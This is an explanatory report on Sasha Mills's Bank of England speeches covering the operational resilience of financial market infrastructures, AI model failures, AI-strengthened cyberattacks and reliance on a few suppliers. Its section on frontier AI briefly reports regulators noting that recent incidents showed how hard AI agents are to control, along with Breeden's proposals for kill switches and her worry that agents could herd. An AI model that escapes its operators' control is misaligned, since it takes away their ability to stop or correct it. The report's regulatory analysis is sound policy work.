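# Sasha Mills on AI operational risk, cyber threats and dependence on a few technology providers

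## Sasha Mills, the institutions she supervises and the UK resilience rules

Sasha Mills is Executive Director for Financial Market Infrastructure at the Bank of England. She leads the supervision of financial market infrastructures (FMIs), the payment systems, clearing houses and securities depositories that make, clear, settle or record payments and trades between households, companies and banks. Each FMI serves many firms at once. Artificial intelligence (AI) is a small subject in her speeches, where she mentions it as one of several sources of trouble and occasionally as a useful tool. Her larger argument is that disruption will happen and that vital services have to recover before it spreads.

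According to her official Bank of England biography, *Sasha Mills*, she has over thirty years' knowledge of financial markets. She came to her current post from the Resolution Directorate, which plans for the orderly failure of banks and clearing houses and which she had led since 2018. Resolution work assumes that some institutions will fail, and her speeches on operations start from much the same assumption. She is also responsible for policy on payments and stablecoins (digital tokens meant to hold a steady value against ordinary money), and she represents the Bank on the international committee that sets standards for payment and settlement systems.

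She still held the post in the autumn of 2026. The industry body Global Digital Finance listed her under the same title for its summit on 1 October (*The Digital Assets Summit*, 2026). According to *Sasha Mills*, a profile by the conference organiser Proof of Talk, the Bank also used that title when it published her speech that day. Sheldon Mills, not Sasha Mills, led the "Mills Review" of AI in retail finance for the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the UK's conduct regulator. Berchem recommends that review to firms looking for regulatory guidance in *Keeping an eye on AI in financial services*.

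### What FMIs do, and why an outage spreads

Most people use an FMI every day without noticing. In a speech to the London Institute of Banking and Finance, published by the Bank of England, Mills called FMIs the "pipes" beneath modern markets. Her examples were tapping a phone to pay, using a card in a shop and settling a bill by direct debit, all of which rely on payment systems.

Less familiar kinds of FMI support financial trades. A central counterparty (CCP), or clearing house, steps between the buyer and the seller of a contract, so that each deals with the CCP and neither takes the loss if the other goes bust. It collects collateral from both to cover such losses. A central securities depository records who owns which shares and bonds, and moves them to the buyer when a trade settles. In *Financial Market Infrastructure (FMI) regulation in a changing world*, Mills (2025) told the chairs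 and chief executives of the UK's FMIs that CCPs clear trillions of pounds' worth of contracts, "day in, day out", and that the UK's securities depository, Euroclear UK & International, settles nearly a trillion pounds of transactions.

In the same speech she said that "in managing risk, FMIs centralise it", and most of her case for regulation depends on this point. For example, a bank with derivatives contracts against fifty other banks has fifty exposures. If all fifty contracts clear through one CCP, the bank has a single exposure, to an institution that holds collateral against it. Any one bank's failure now does less damage, but all fifty-one banks depend on the same CCP and will all have a problem if it stops working.

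Mills illustrated the benefit with the 2008 collapse of the American investment bank Lehman Brothers. Lehman's creditors dealt with the losses on its cleared derivatives fairly easily because they could draw on collateral the firm had left with its CCPs, but they spent years on the uncleared positions. Mills argued that the success with cleared derivatives is part of the reason CCPs are now so central to the financial system.

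Mills described how a failure at an FMI would spread to the firms that use it. These firms are often systemically important themselves, and those using the UK's CCPs include large global banks. An outage at a payment system reduces the liquidity (ready money) of every firm waiting to be paid. If a securities depository stops, shares and bonds don't arrive, and firms that meant to pledge them as collateral cannot do so. Mills warned that a significant disruption "could rapidly escalate" into wider financial and economic turmoil.

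Mills bases this part of her argument more on the structure of the financial system than on past cases. She cited the CrowdStrike incident of summer 2024, when a faulty update from a security-software company crashed computers around the world, but said it had not severely affected the FMIs. Neither that incident nor Lehman involved an FMI outage spreading through the system. Her reasoning is still fairly strong, because the system's dependence on FMIs is clear and nobody would want to wait for such an outage to show the danger. It does not establish how long an outage must last before it becomes dangerous, and the Bank's rules leave much of that question to the FMIs.

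### The operational resilience policy, step by step

The Bank defines operational resilience as the ability to prevent, respond to, recover from and learn from disruption. Mills explained the Bank's policy through an imagined phone call in her speech to the London Institute of Banking and Finance, which she gave on 30 April 2024, according to PYMNTS's *BoE Urges UK Payment Firms to Upgrade Operational Resilience*.

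At 7am, the chief executive of a payment operator phones to say that the firm's critical technology is down and it cannot authorise or settle new payments. Nobody yet knows why, but the cause might be a cyberattack, a data centre damaged by extreme weather, or a software change that went wrong. Around the country, people cannot buy coffee, businesses cannot pay for materials, and social media is full of posts about the outage.

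Mills wants the chief executive to tell her which services the failure has hit and which components they depend on. She also wants to hear that the firm has prepared for this kind of event and can restore service before the payments system as a whole is in serious danger. A firm can only give those answers at 7am if it did the work months earlier, and the policy sets out that work.

The FMI first identifies its important business services, meaning those whose disruption could threaten financial stability. For a large operator, authorising card payments would surely qualify, but running its marketing website would not.

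For each important service, the firm then sets an impact tolerance, which is the most disruption the service can suffer before financial stability is at risk. The Bank wants this expressed as a length of time, though Mills said FMIs should consider whether other measures would help as well. If the operator in her example had chosen four hours (an invented figure), it would have to restore the service by 11am after the 7am failure. A recovery plan that took until mid-afternoon would be inadequate, however good the firm's defences were. Mills pointed out that the firm must also check recovered data for accuracy and completeness before using it in critical processes. These checks would use up some of the four hours.

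An operator cannot work out a sensible tolerance from its own systems alone, because the harm falls on the banks, shops and employers waiting for payments. Mills therefore wanted FMIs to consult their participants and the wider market more than they had so far. Payment operators also have an impact tolerance for payments across the entire system to consider, set by the Financial Policy Committee, the Bank committee responsible for risks to the financial system as a whole.

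The FMI next maps the people, processes, technology, facilities and information that each important service needs. Outside companies supply much of the technology, so a useful map has to include them. Mills was firm that an FMI stays responsible for its own resilience even where regulators oversee a supplier directly.

Once the map is complete, the FMI tests whether it can recover within its tolerance under "extreme but plausible" scenarios. Mills spent longer on this than on anything else in the speech. Her two examples were the loss of an important outside provider and a severe cyberattack on several data centres at once. She wanted each scenario to state the cause of the disruption, its scale (how many services, participants or transactions, and for how long) and the weaknesses under test. She also wanted FMIs to base the scenarios on their own maps of their vulnerabilities rather than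 use off-the-shelf ones. She considered tabletop discussions insufficient and said FMIs should add more realistic tests that cover the recovery of all critical systems and data. These should include their participants and critical suppliers, for instance through sector-wide exercises.

Finally, the FMI repairs the weaknesses it has found, and it should act faster on those that could do more damage to the financial sector. Mills saw a difficulty in funding this work, because the FMIs that the Bank regulates are often subsidiaries of large groups, some of them international, and may bring in only a fraction of group revenue. A parent company could easily underinvest in a small British subsidiary whose failure would mostly hurt other people, so she told parent companies to direct enough resources to their FMIs.

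The policy assumes that some disruptions will get through even excellent defences, and that the Bank should judge results and leave the choice of technology to the firms. These assumptions largely determine how AI fits into the policy, which covers AI-related disruptions at an FMI without needing separate AI rules. If an AI model failed, or AI made an attack stronger, Mills would be alerted in the same way as if a data centre had flooded, and the same time limit would apply.

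The weak point is probably the choice of scenarios. The FMI is the first to judge what is "plausible". If it cannot imagine a certain kind of failure, it will not test for it, and may still pass every test it sets itself. Mills seems to have had this in mind when she urged firms to "think the unthinkable" and warned that yesterday's unlikely event may be tomorrow's reality. Her supervisors can challenge scenarios that are too mild, but even a good set goes out of date where threats are changing quickly.

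The Bank gave FMIs several years, until the end of March 2025, to show that they could stay within their impact tolerances. With less than a year to go, Mills said that many of them still had considerable work to do. She also said the date was "not the end of the story", because risks, technologies and attackers' techniques would keep changing. In February 2025, she repeated the message to the FMIs' leaders, calling the deadline a significant milestone but "not the last piece of the puzzle". The Bank still described the work as under way more than a year after the deadline. In June 2026, Deputy Governor Sarah Breeden wrote in its annual report on FMI supervision (Bank of England, 2026) that "we are strengthening operational resilience", at home and through international work.

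### Her public record, and how little of it concerns AI

Mills speaks in public several times a year, mostly about digital assets, which are money and securities in the form of tokens on shared electronic records (distributed ledgers). Resilience is her other recurring subject. Besides the two speeches on FMI regulation, she has given *From new ideas to new market structures* to the Association for Financial Markets in Europe (AFME) in Amsterdam (Mills, 2025) and a talk at The Tokenisation Summit, which the Bank published on 29 January 2026 (Regulation Tomorrow, 2026). The Bank of England's *Speeches* list for mid-April to early December 2026 includes only one of her speeches, "New horizons: the legal and commercial frontier of digital assets", from 1 October.

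| Date | Audience | Main subject | AI content |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 April 2024 | London Institute of Banking and Finance | Operational resilience of FMIs | One paragraph, mostly on risks |
| 10 February 2025 | FMI chairs, chief executives and independent directors | Priorities for FMI regulation | One sentence on AI, one on machine learning, both on benefits |
| 8 October 2025 | AFME, Amsterdam | Distributed ledgers, stablecoins, new kinds of FMI | Two sentences, both on benefits |
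| 29 January 2026 | The Tokenisation Summit | Stablecoins, tokenised collateral | None |
| 1 October 2026 | Hogan Lovells and Global Digital Finance summit | Moving digital assets into practical use | None in Proof of Talk's summary |

Mills named benefits for both the FMIs and the Bank. In February 2025 she saw "huge potential" in using AI to monitor market activity and risk, which she presented as a way to make FMIs more resilient. She also thought that machine learning and greater computing power might let her supervisors assess firms more often and more widely from their desks, for example by running stress tests more often and against a broader range of scenarios. In Amsterdam she said that AI, machine learning and other uses of data could improve how FMIs run their operations and build resilience.

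Nearly all of this concerns what AI could do. She gave no figures and no example of an FMI that had caught a problem earlier because of AI. The only current practice she described is at the Bank itself, which asks firms in the Digital Securities Sandbox to submit their regulatory documents in a machine-readable format so that it can use AI in reviewing them. The sandbox lets firms issue, trade and settle securities on distributed ledgers within set limits.

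Mills names AI as a danger in only one of the four speeches up to January 2026. That speech, from April 2024, has a short passage on the risks of adopting AI and its use in cyberattacks. By January 2026 she was speaking of an "ever-evolving threat landscape" without saying what was in it. Her specific warnings about AI are therefore her oldest remarks on the subject, and they predate the much more capable systems of 2025 and 2026.

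Her other engagements don't change this picture much. The Bank of England's *Diary List for Sasha Mills* includes a panel at Eurofi, a European financial policy forum, on 11 September 2024, with "AI use cases" in its title. That autumn she gave two speeches on digital assets, *Innovation in Digital Assets in the Financial System and the Bank* (2024) and *Beyond faster horses* (2024). In July 2025 she spoke at City Week in London about the digitalisation of wholesale markets. Wu and Scrivens, of the law firm Hogan Lovells, highlighted her plan to link the Bank's settlement system to outside ledgers. She gave evidence to the House of Lords Financial Services Regulation Committee on 11 March 2026, and in June she was due to join a panel in Paris on non-dollar stablecoins. According to Proof of Talk's summary, the October 2026 speech set out five commitments on innovation: to focus on outcomes,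 support testing and growth, make the Bank's processes clearer, bring the industry together and work with authorities abroad.

Mills's thin record on AI doesn't imply indifference, because she was invited to speak about tokens and ledgers. As a supervisor who judges outcomes, she also has less reason than most to single out a technology, and she told the Amsterdam audience that what matters most is "not the technology itself". Others at the Bank have addressed AI more directly. In May 2026 its Governor, Andrew Bailey, gave a speech in Sheffield titled "Can AI make cutlery?"

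## When an AI system fails inside a firm or at its supplier

In the April 2024 speech, which the Bank of England published, Mills grouped AI with cloud services and distributed ledgers. She said these technologies can make FMIs more efficient and better at managing risk, but also bring risks that FMIs must manage, whether they adopt the technology themselves or their customers and suppliers do. A payment operator that banned AI internally would therefore still have to check whether its software supplier had used AI to write updates.

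Mills did not analyse how an AI model fails, either in that speech or in the three that followed up to January 2026. She came closest in February 2025, when she gave FMIs a general warning to be mindful of the risks involved in changing their technology. The analysis comes instead from the Financial Policy Committee (FPC), which set out its view of AI in April 2025 in the Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* (2025).

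### Stopped models and wrong models

A model can fail by stopping, or by continuing to run but giving wrong answers. The FPC discussed these under separate headings. Its example of a model stopping was an outage of one or more widely used models that leaves many firms unable to make time-critical payments.

Most of its other concerns were about wrong answers. Some advanced models keep learning from new data, so their outputs can change after a firm has tested them. Their complexity makes the outputs hard to predict or explain, so staff may be unable to tell a mistake from a clever result. The quality of the answers also depends on the data, and firms struggle to check very large training sets for relevance, quality and bias.

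The FPC drew on a 2024 survey of financial firms by the Bank and the FCA. Around half of the respondents said they had only a "partial understanding" of the AI technologies they used, and the FPC noted that many firms used models from outside vendors. Of the AI uses that firms reported, 55% involved some autonomous decision-making, but only 2% were fully autonomous. Firms have very likely handed more decisions to AI since then.

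Wrong answers become a problem for the whole financial system when many firms share them. If lenders all built on the same open-source component and it had a hidden flaw, they could all misjudge the same risk and misprice credit. The FPC compared this with the collective mispricing of risk before the 2008 crisis.

The FPC took its examples of wrong answers mainly from lending, insurance and trading, but wrong answers could harm FMIs too. A clearing house that relied on a faulty model to set collateral could collect too little for months without any outage. Mills's favourite use of AI, monitoring market activity and risk, has the same weakness, because when a model misses a danger, its output looks the same as when there is no danger.

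### An invented example: screening ten million payments

Suppose a payment operator handles 10 million payments a day and screens them for fraud with a supplier's AI model. The figures in this example are invented, but the use is realistic because 64% of firms in the 2024 survey were using AI to detect fraud or planned to.

Suppose the model goes down at 9am. Payments queue up, alarms go off, and by 9:40 the operator has switched to a simpler rule, which holds any payment above £5,000 to an account the payer has never paid before. If the operator has set an impact tolerance of four hours, it has recovered well within it. The simpler rule will miss some fraud and hold up some honest payments, so the service is worse, but everybody knows that and when it began.

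Suppose instead that the supplier updates the model overnight, and the new version wrongly blocks 5% of payments, or 500,000 a day (about 21,000 an hour). The servers are up and the model responds promptly, so every system shows as working. The operator has promised to restore the service within four hours, but nobody starts counting those hours because the service never appears to have stopped.

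If payments arrive evenly through the day, a total outage of four hours holds up about 1.7 million of them. The faulty update would take 80 hours, a little over three days, to affect as many. The comparison is crude because payments caught in an outage mostly go through late, whereas a blocked payment may never go through, and because the model probably wouldn't block payments at random. The harm could be severe if the 5% included a few very large transfers between banks, or most of the wages due that Friday. But half a million refused card payments scattered around the country, though miserable for customers, might not threaten financial stability, which is what the tolerance protects.

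If the operator normally blocks 20,000 payments a day, an update that wrongly blocked 5% of all payments would raise that number to 520,000. Anyone who looked at a chart of refusals would notice, and customers would quickly complain. An update that wrongly blocked 0.2% would only double the usual number, which the operator might mistake for a rise in attempted fraud. An update that let fraud through could be even harder to spot, because some victims would not find out for weeks.

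### How far the rules catch a wrong model

In April 2024 Mills demanded that FMIs check recovered data before using it, which shows she recognised that a system can be back up and still be wrong. But she was talking about data that a firm restores after an incident. When nobody notices a model's errors, nobody restores any data, so nothing prompts the check. The check would be useful later, in the clean-up, when the operator has half a million records that label honest payments as suspected fraud.

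Mills's suggestion that FMIs consider measures other than time suits this kind of failure better, though she gave no examples. The operator might add a limit on errors, such as wrongly refusing no more than 1% of payments in any day. That is 100,000 payments, and the faulty update would exceed the limit in just under five hours. To apply the limit, the operator must know which refusals are wrong, and it cannot rely on the model to identify them. It would need people to review a sample of the refusals, or it could run the old version alongside the new one and investigate the cases where the two disagree.

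The binding rules leave room for a limit of this kind. The Bank of England's *Operational Resilience part of the Code of Practice*, in force for payment operators since March 2022, defines an impact tolerance as the "maximum tolerable level of disruption". This need not be measured only in hours, although operators must take international recovery times into account. They must also test themselves against circumstances that vary in nature, severity and duration, and a model that runs but gives wrong answers would surely be a reasonable scenario to test. The Bank can fine an operator that breaks the code or disqualify its managers, but the code doesn't require operators to count wrong payments. Each operator's board approves its tolerance, and a board that thinks of disruption as downtime will probably approve one measured in hours.

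The Bank has considered the problem of wrong data before. Mills mentioned in the same speech that the FPC's 2022 cyber stress test used a hypothetical data integrity problem in retail payments.

The Bank of England's (2026) amendments to the code will cover part of the gap from 18 March 2027. They define an operational incident as one that disrupts a service to outside users or affects the availability, authenticity, integrity or confidentiality of their data. Half a million wrongly blocked payments would meet that definition even if every server were working.

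However, the operator will only have to report the incident if it reasonably believes there is a risk of prolonged disruption to an important business service, or a risk to UK financial stability. In the accompanying policy statement, *Operational resilience* (2026), the Bank of England tells FMIs to define "prolonged" conservatively, within their impact tolerances, so the test again depends on time. An operator whose tolerance is set only in hours may have no good way to decide whether a 5% error counts, and it cannot report an error it hasn't noticed.

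If the operator caught the bad update in testing, that would be a near miss, which the new incident reports don't cover. The operator might still have to tell the Bank, because a general rule requires FMIs to disclose anything the Bank would reasonably expect to be told. In April 2025 the FPC said it would be important to understand where AI adoption had led to incidents or near misses, and it listed AI-related incident reporting as a possible future source of information. The general rule should produce some of that information, but how much will depend on what each FMI thinks its supervisor would want to know.

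### Mills's case for judging outcomes

In October 2025 Mills summed up her preference for judging outcomes as "same risk, same regulatory outcome". She argued that the Bank can treat old and new systems consistently, and respond better to emerging risks, if it focuses on the activity and not only on who performs it. In January 2026, speaking about tokenised collateral rather than AI, she said the Bank "aims to avoid mandating or prohibiting specific technologies".

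The argument applies fairly well to AI. A shopkeeper whose payment fails doesn't care whether the cause was a neural network or a typing error in an older program. Rules written for one kind of model would also go out of date quickly. The FPC's concerns about models that keep learning, for example, apply to some kinds of AI but hardly to others.

The approach also involves talking with firms about their new technology. Mills said she might ask an established firm that wanted to introduce something new whether the change would bring new risks and how the firm plans to manage them. She might also ask what new dependencies or conflicts would arise, how the firm will govern them, and how it will manage the transition.

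Mills's questions are about new technology in general, but they suit the payment operator well. The new risk is that the model blocks legitimate payments. The new dependency is on a supplier that can change the model overnight. On governance, somebody at the operator needs the authority to refuse an update, and somebody has to be able to switch the model off at any hour. For the transition, the operator could run each new version for a few weeks without letting it block payments. A firm with good answers to all these questions would probably have caught the bad update before it stopped any payments.

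Timing is the weak point, because a firm adopts a model once but the supplier may update it every month. Mills described her conversations with firms as an ongoing dialogue, but supervisors can't be there for every update, so the firm has to keep asking itself the same questions. A more serious problem is that judging outcomes only works if someone measures the right outcome, and the faulty update would have scored perfectly on a measure of hours alone.

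### Breeden on autonomous agents

At a European Central Bank forum in Sintra in June 2026, Deputy Governor Sarah Breeden questioned whether this kind of regulation is enough. AI agents can carry out a chain of actions on their own, and Breeden (2026) said in *Agents of change* that the Bank's frameworks "were not built to contemplate autonomous agents". She also thought it unrealistic to rely on a human in the loop for everything an agent does. Simple arithmetic supports her, since spending ten seconds on each of the operator's 10 million daily payments would take about 3,500 people working eight-hour shifts every day.

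Breeden suggested that more sophisticated frameworks for governance and accountability may be needed. Her other ideas were more concrete, but she posed most of them as questions.

On trading, Mills said that firms still used autonomous AI mostly for lower-risk tasks such as research, but that this could change quickly. If many agents responded to the same trigger in the same way, they could worsen a market panic. She asked whether markets need guardrails, similar to circuit breakers or kill switches, to limit or stop trading across the market if faulty models caused a meltdown. She also asked whether developers could include public policy goals in agents' objectives. The Bank is running simulations with the Bank for International Settlements and Germany's Bundesbank to find out which design features lead agents to herd.

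Mills's main concern about recovery was cyberattack. She asked whether key firms should have a completely separate back-up system, or be able to rebuild their core systems quickly from "bare metal", meaning empty machines. She also raised the possibility of one institution taking over another's basic functions during a disruption, citing Ukraine's "Power Banking" programme.

A separate back-up helps when a model stops, but if the back-up runs the same faulty version, it will wrongly block the same 5% of payments. A kill switch is more useful when a model is running but making errors, because it stops the model. Existing policy deals with stopped systems fairly well, provided that someone notices the error and a simpler rule is ready to take over. Breeden was talking about trading, but the reasoning also applies to payment screening. Popowicz (2026) reported in *Bailey calls for AI kill switch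 ahead of regulation* that the Bank's Governor had taken up the idea of a kill switch by the end of September.

When an AI agent pays for something on a customer's behalf, the purchase can be wrong even if the payment system works properly. If someone asks an agent to refill the fridge and it buys far too much butter, the system can still authorise the payment correctly and settle it on time, with no breach of the resilience policy. Breeden asked how customers can give secure consent, especially to a series of purchases, and who is liable when a transaction is wrong or fraudulent. She expected regulation and industry standards to settle these questions, and the Treasury plans to consult on how payments regulation should adapt.

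This is mostly consistent with what Mills has said. Breeden said that the Bank must keep asking whether technology-agnostic rules are sufficient, but she did not say that they had failed. Mills had already accepted in October 2025 that the Bank may sometimes need to clarify or adapt its rules. Breeden also considers how agents behave together. The questions Mills described go to one firm at a time, and every firm could answer them well even if all their agents sold the same bonds in the same minute.

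They could conflict over back-up systems. A rule that every key firm must have a separate back-up would come very close to prescribing technology, which Mills said the Bank doesn't do. The Bank could avoid the conflict by requiring firms to recover within a set time even when they can no longer trust their main system, and letting them choose how. Breeden left open which kind of rule she would prefer.

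## Cyberattacks made stronger by AI

Mills warned about AI and cyberattacks in a single sentence of her April 2024 speech, which the Bank of England published. She said some technologies may heighten the threat from malicious actors, and gave as examples AI and quantum computing "being leveraged to make cyber-attacks more powerful". She did not say how AI would do this, or how soon.

Her example of an attack on several data centres at once is more informative. An FMI keeps a second data centre so that a fire or flood at one site doesn't stop the service. But if both sites run the same software, they share its flaws, and an attack that works on one can be used on the other within minutes. Mills did not connect this scenario with AI, but AI makes it more plausible because an attacker can run many copies of an agent against many sites at the same time.

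In February 2025 Mills told the FMIs' leaders that cyber threats and third-party providers posed "some of the most significant risks" to their operational resilience. These risks overlap because an attacker can reach many firms through a shared supplier. She attributed the growing importance of resilience to geopolitical volatility and did not mention attackers using AI.

### The guidance she promised

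In the same speech, Mills said the Bank planned more detailed guidance to formalise its expectations for cyber resilience, but she gave no date. She wanted FMIs to get better at identifying and preventing attacks, at testing themselves, and at detecting attackers who get in, responding to them and recovering safely.

Proposals took 21 months to appear. In its June 2026 annual report on FMI supervision, the Bank of England said that it would consult on technology and cyber risks at the end of the year, together with the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), its arm that supervises banks and insurers. On 19 November the regulators proposed guidance on preparing for cyberattacks and recovering from them, according to Investment Week's *UK regulators set cyberattack expectations as incidents rise* (2026). This is very probably what Mills had promised. Shepherd (2026), in *Financial watchdogs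 urge banks to bolster cyber resilience*, reported that the regulators want boards to take charge of cyber risk. The guidance is still a proposal, so it does not yet require anything of FMIs.

Since October 2025, FMIs have had "effective practices" on cyber response and recovery, which the Bank, the PRA and the FCA published using firms' self-assessments. According to A&O Shearman's *UK regulators publish effective practices on cyber response and recovery capabilities* (2025), the more mature firms define their critical service levels with a broader set of measures than duration alone. Mills had suggested in 2024 that FMIs consider measures other than duration, so at least some firms were doing this.

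The Bank's annual report refers FMIs to these practices and lists some of the capabilities the Bank expects. An FMI should be able to restore critical data from "immutable" back-ups, which nobody can alter, and rebuild its critical applications and core infrastructure. It should also be able to switch to a third site or a stand-in service. A stand-in that ran different software would be a good defence against the attack on several data centres, because the attacker's method would probably not work on it.

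### CBEST, SIMEX and the cyber stress tests

In April 2024, Mills referred to three kinds of test, of which CBEST comes closest to a real attack. Testers start from intelligence about who might attack a particular firm and how, then use those methods to try to break into its systems. The Bank puts individual FMIs through CBEST in a cycle, follows up on any weaknesses found, and publishes the general lessons every year. The results go out of date fairly quickly because the firm's software and the attackers' tools both keep changing.

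SIMEX is a sector-wide crisis rehearsal that Liz Oakes, a member of the FPC, described in a May 2026 speech published by the Bank of England. Every two years, around 40 of the most systemically important firms and FMIs work through a realistic crisis with the authorities. Past exercises have covered severe cyberattacks and a major infrastructure failure outside finance.

The FPC's cyber stress test, now called the Cyber and Operational Resilience Stress Test (CORST), also runs every two years, but on paper. Firms take part voluntarily and report how they would respond. The scenario usually starts with a cyberattack that has already breached firms' defences, so that the test focuses on response and recovery.

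Oakes said the lessons of the 2022 round, on corrupted payments data, included testing contingency plans with FMIs and giving customers credit so that they could keep buying things. The 2024 round simulated a suspected cyberattack that disrupted firms' connection to the settlement system for government debt. Afterwards, the FCA clarified that the duty to treat customers fairly should not stop firms from prioritising the payments that matter most to financial stability. The authorities also helped the industry publish guidance on disconnection, which is a difficult decision because a bank that cuts its link to an infected system protects itself but also stops the payments that run over that link.

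In 2026, SIMEX and CORST use the same scenario, a global disruption at a cloud provider. The FPC will publish its CORST findings in summer 2027.

The stress tests begin after the defences have failed, so their lessons hold whether the attacker used AI or a stolen password. For the same reason, they don't measure how often attackers will succeed, which is what AI is most likely to change. The tests are also limited because firms volunteer to take part and describe their own responses on paper, although Mills had told FMIs to go beyond tabletop exercises.

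The Bank's latest review of the FMIs' self-assessments looked at recovery from severe cyberattacks and supplier outages, and found general but "uneven" progress. The Bank told FMIs to keep making their scenarios more severe.

### What changed in 2026

In 2024, Mills described cyberattacks made stronger by AI as a possibility. Two years later, Oakes called two specific models, Mythos from the AI company Anthropic and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, a "step change in cyber capability" that could greatly reduce the cost of an attack and speed up the use of newly discovered flaws. She expected similar models to follow soon. She also said defenders can use AI to map their systems and find weak spots they would otherwise miss.

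Oakes also cited the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the UK's technical authority on cyber security, which reported over 200 nationally significant incidents in 2025, up from 89 in 2024. That rise came before Mythos and GPT-5.5, so firms already had good reason to improve their defences.

The Bank, the FCA and the Treasury issued a joint statement on 15 May 2026, a date given in Regulation Tomorrow's *BoE, FCA and HM Treasury publish joint statement on frontier AI models* (2026). In the official text, on the website of the FCA, the authorities said that frontier models (the most advanced ones) already exceed what a skilled practitioner could achieve in cyber work, and do it faster, more cheaply and on a larger scale. They asked firms, including FMIs, to act in several areas:

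- Boards should understand the risk, and spending should take account of old systems that vendors no longer support.
- Firms should repair flaws "more quickly, more frequently, and at scale", with automation where appropriate.
- Firms should know what outside software they rely on, including open-source code, and be ready to fix flaws that others find in it.
- Firms should limit what an intruder could reach, consider AI-enabled defences, and be able to recover quickly.

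The authorities added that they did not intend to introduce new expectations. This fits Mills's view that rules about outcomes can work for new technology. But regulators usually restate existing rules only when they doubt that firms are applying them to the new problem. The Bank of England's *Frontier AI* also offers practical help on how to design a "harness", the software around a model, so that defenders can use the model in a controlled way.

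At the end of August, Bank of England Governor Bailey told the G20 that the risks of frontier AI "will not respect national borders" (Fitzgerald, *New AI models pose risk to global financial system*, 2026). On 26 November, the FPC said in the Bank's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) that cyber and operational risks "have risen significantly". It highlighted progress in AI agents and in open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The developer of an open-weight model cannot cut off a criminal who already has a copy. The FPC also noted that recent incidents had shown how hard it is to control agents. Some of the danger therefore comes from systems that nobody meant to use as weapons.

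These warnings hold even if attackers invent no new methods. If AI lets attackers try existing methods on many more targets in less time, the victims will mostly be those who left weaknesses unfixed. In May the authorities similarly said they expected firms that had underinvested in the basics of cyber security to become progressively more exposed.

The authorities' assessments support Mills's view of the direction of change. But "more powerful" is imprecise, because Oakes and the authorities were also concerned about speed and cost. An FMI that does the basics well is probably fairly well protected for now, but that may change if the models keep getting more skilled.

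### Whether recovery is enough

In its June 2026 annual report, the Bank told FMIs to "continue to assume that an attack will succeed" and to keep investing in recovery. This applies Mills's 2024 position to AI. Its big advantage is that FMIs don't have to predict how an attacker will get in, but a recovered system may still have the flaw the attacker used.

Suppose a payment operator with an impact tolerance of four hours can repair 50 flaws a week, and new AI tools start finding 80 (these figures are invented). After ten weeks it has 300 known, unrepaired flaws. Most are probably harmless, but attackers use one of them to bring down the service. The operator restores it in three hours, within its tolerance. If the flaw is still there, the attackers can return the same afternoon. Five such attacks in a week would stop payments for 15 hours in total, even though each outage was within the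 tolerance.

A tolerance for each disruption therefore works poorly against attackers who keep coming back. An operator's board could add a limit on total downtime in a week. Defining recovery to include closing the attacker's way in would also help, though it would make the four-hour target harder to meet.

If an intruder got in six weeks before the attack, back-ups made during those six weeks may contain whatever the intruder left behind, and making them immutable only preserves it. The operator may then have to rebuild its systems from clean software, which takes longer than restoring a back-up.

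The FPC has allowed for cases like this. Oakes explained that its tolerance for critical payments requires firms to make them on their intended date, even in a severe disruption. If restoring the service is impossible or would harm financial stability, firms should have other measures ready. The Bank now also expects FMIs to provide a minimum level of their most critical services during recovery, and it is studying outages that last several days. The main test in Mills's 2024 speech was whether the service came back in time, and the newer work deals more directly with what happens if it doesn't.

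Some damage can't be undone, such as the theft of data. Broken encryption would be worse, because attackers might be able to read or forge messages, and a restored system that used the same encryption would be just as exposed. Mills's remark about quantum computing is relevant here because a powerful enough quantum computer could break much of the encryption now in use.

*Bank of England warns UK firms to act now on quantum security* (Clancy, 2026) reports that the Bank stressed the need for speed at an industry roundtable in November 2026. Regulators then urged banks and insurers to make contingency plans for weaknesses in encryption, because advances in AI had added to the uncertainty. They did not change the deadlines for moving to quantum-resistant methods (Business Quarter, *Regulators urge banks to prepare for encryption risks*, 2026). Mills had named AI and quantum computing as separate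 examples, but firms now have to plan for both together.

FMIs need to prevent attacks as well as plan for recovery, and the first aim of the guidance Mills promised was to identify and prevent incidents. Good basic security is probably the cheapest protection an FMI can buy, because there is no need to recover from an attack that fails.

### Repairs that cause outages

The obvious response is to repair flaws faster. In November 2026 the Bank, the PRA and the FCA warned that AI is shortening the time between the discovery of a flaw and an attack that uses it. The warning appeared in non-binding practices, separate from the cyber consultation, according to Financial News' *UK regulators warn AI is shrinking the time firms have to patch* (2026).

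Every repair, or "patch", changes a working system, and changes sometimes break things, as CrowdStrike's faulty update did in 2024. When Mills warned FMIs in February 2025 about "introducing significant changes to the technology they use", she was probably thinking more of large projects than of routine patches. The Bank's supervisors do review major transformation programmes, but they could hardly review every patch.

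The more patches an operator installs, the more outages it can expect from them. Suppose one patch in 500 causes an outage. An operator that installs 10 a month can expect an outage about every four years. At 200 a month, it can expect one every two and a half months. If it also cuts testing to save time and the failure rate doubles, it can expect one about every five weeks. These rates are invented, but they show how a process that seemed safe could become a regular source of outages without anyone attacking the operator.

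*Central banks monitoring global cyber security threat* (Morina, 2026) reported that in October 2026 security agencies urged organisations to install updates immediately or take systems offline. A company can take its website offline for a weekend, but a payment operator that took its core system offline would cause the disruption that its impact tolerance is meant to limit. An update could also go wrong. Mills's imagined 7am phone call allowed for a failed software change, and the operator would have the same few hours to recover from its own bad patch as from an attack.

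In the May statement, the authorities recognised the danger and asked firms to speed up repairs "while mitigating the operational risks from doing so", but left firms to work out how. Mills's advice to repair the most damaging flaws first helps, but an FMI would also need to weigh the damage a bad patch could do. One compromise is to patch one data centre first and leave the other on the old version for a day, so that the service can run from the second site if the patch fails. Attackers could still use the flaw at the second site during that day, so the operator would want to restrict access there until it has patched that site too.

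## Dependence on a few providers and the critical third parties regime

An FMI can patch one data centre before the other only if it controls both. If it rents computing power from a cloud company, that company decides when to patch the underlying systems, and a bad patch can hit many customers at once. The 2024 CrowdStrike outage spread similarly, through a supplier that many organisations shared. In February 2025 Mills told the FMIs' leaders that the outage showed why the Bank's work on outside suppliers was important, and why it was important for firms to find such risks "ahead of time".

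### Mills's argument for direct oversight

Mills had set out the reasoning in an April 2024 speech published by the Bank of England. She started with the problem that many firms rely on the same few suppliers, citing the FPC's view that growing reliance on a small number of third parties for vital services "could increase financial stability risks".

She also said that cloud computing and data analytics help firms to modernise, and may be more resilient than anything a firm or FMI could build for itself. This is plausible, since a large cloud company can afford many data centres and a big security team, and a small British subsidiary of an international group often cannot. But she said no single firm or FMI can adequately monitor or manage the risks that some of these suppliers pose to the system. She concluded that regulators need to oversee the most important suppliers directly, though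 each FMI stays responsible for its own resilience.

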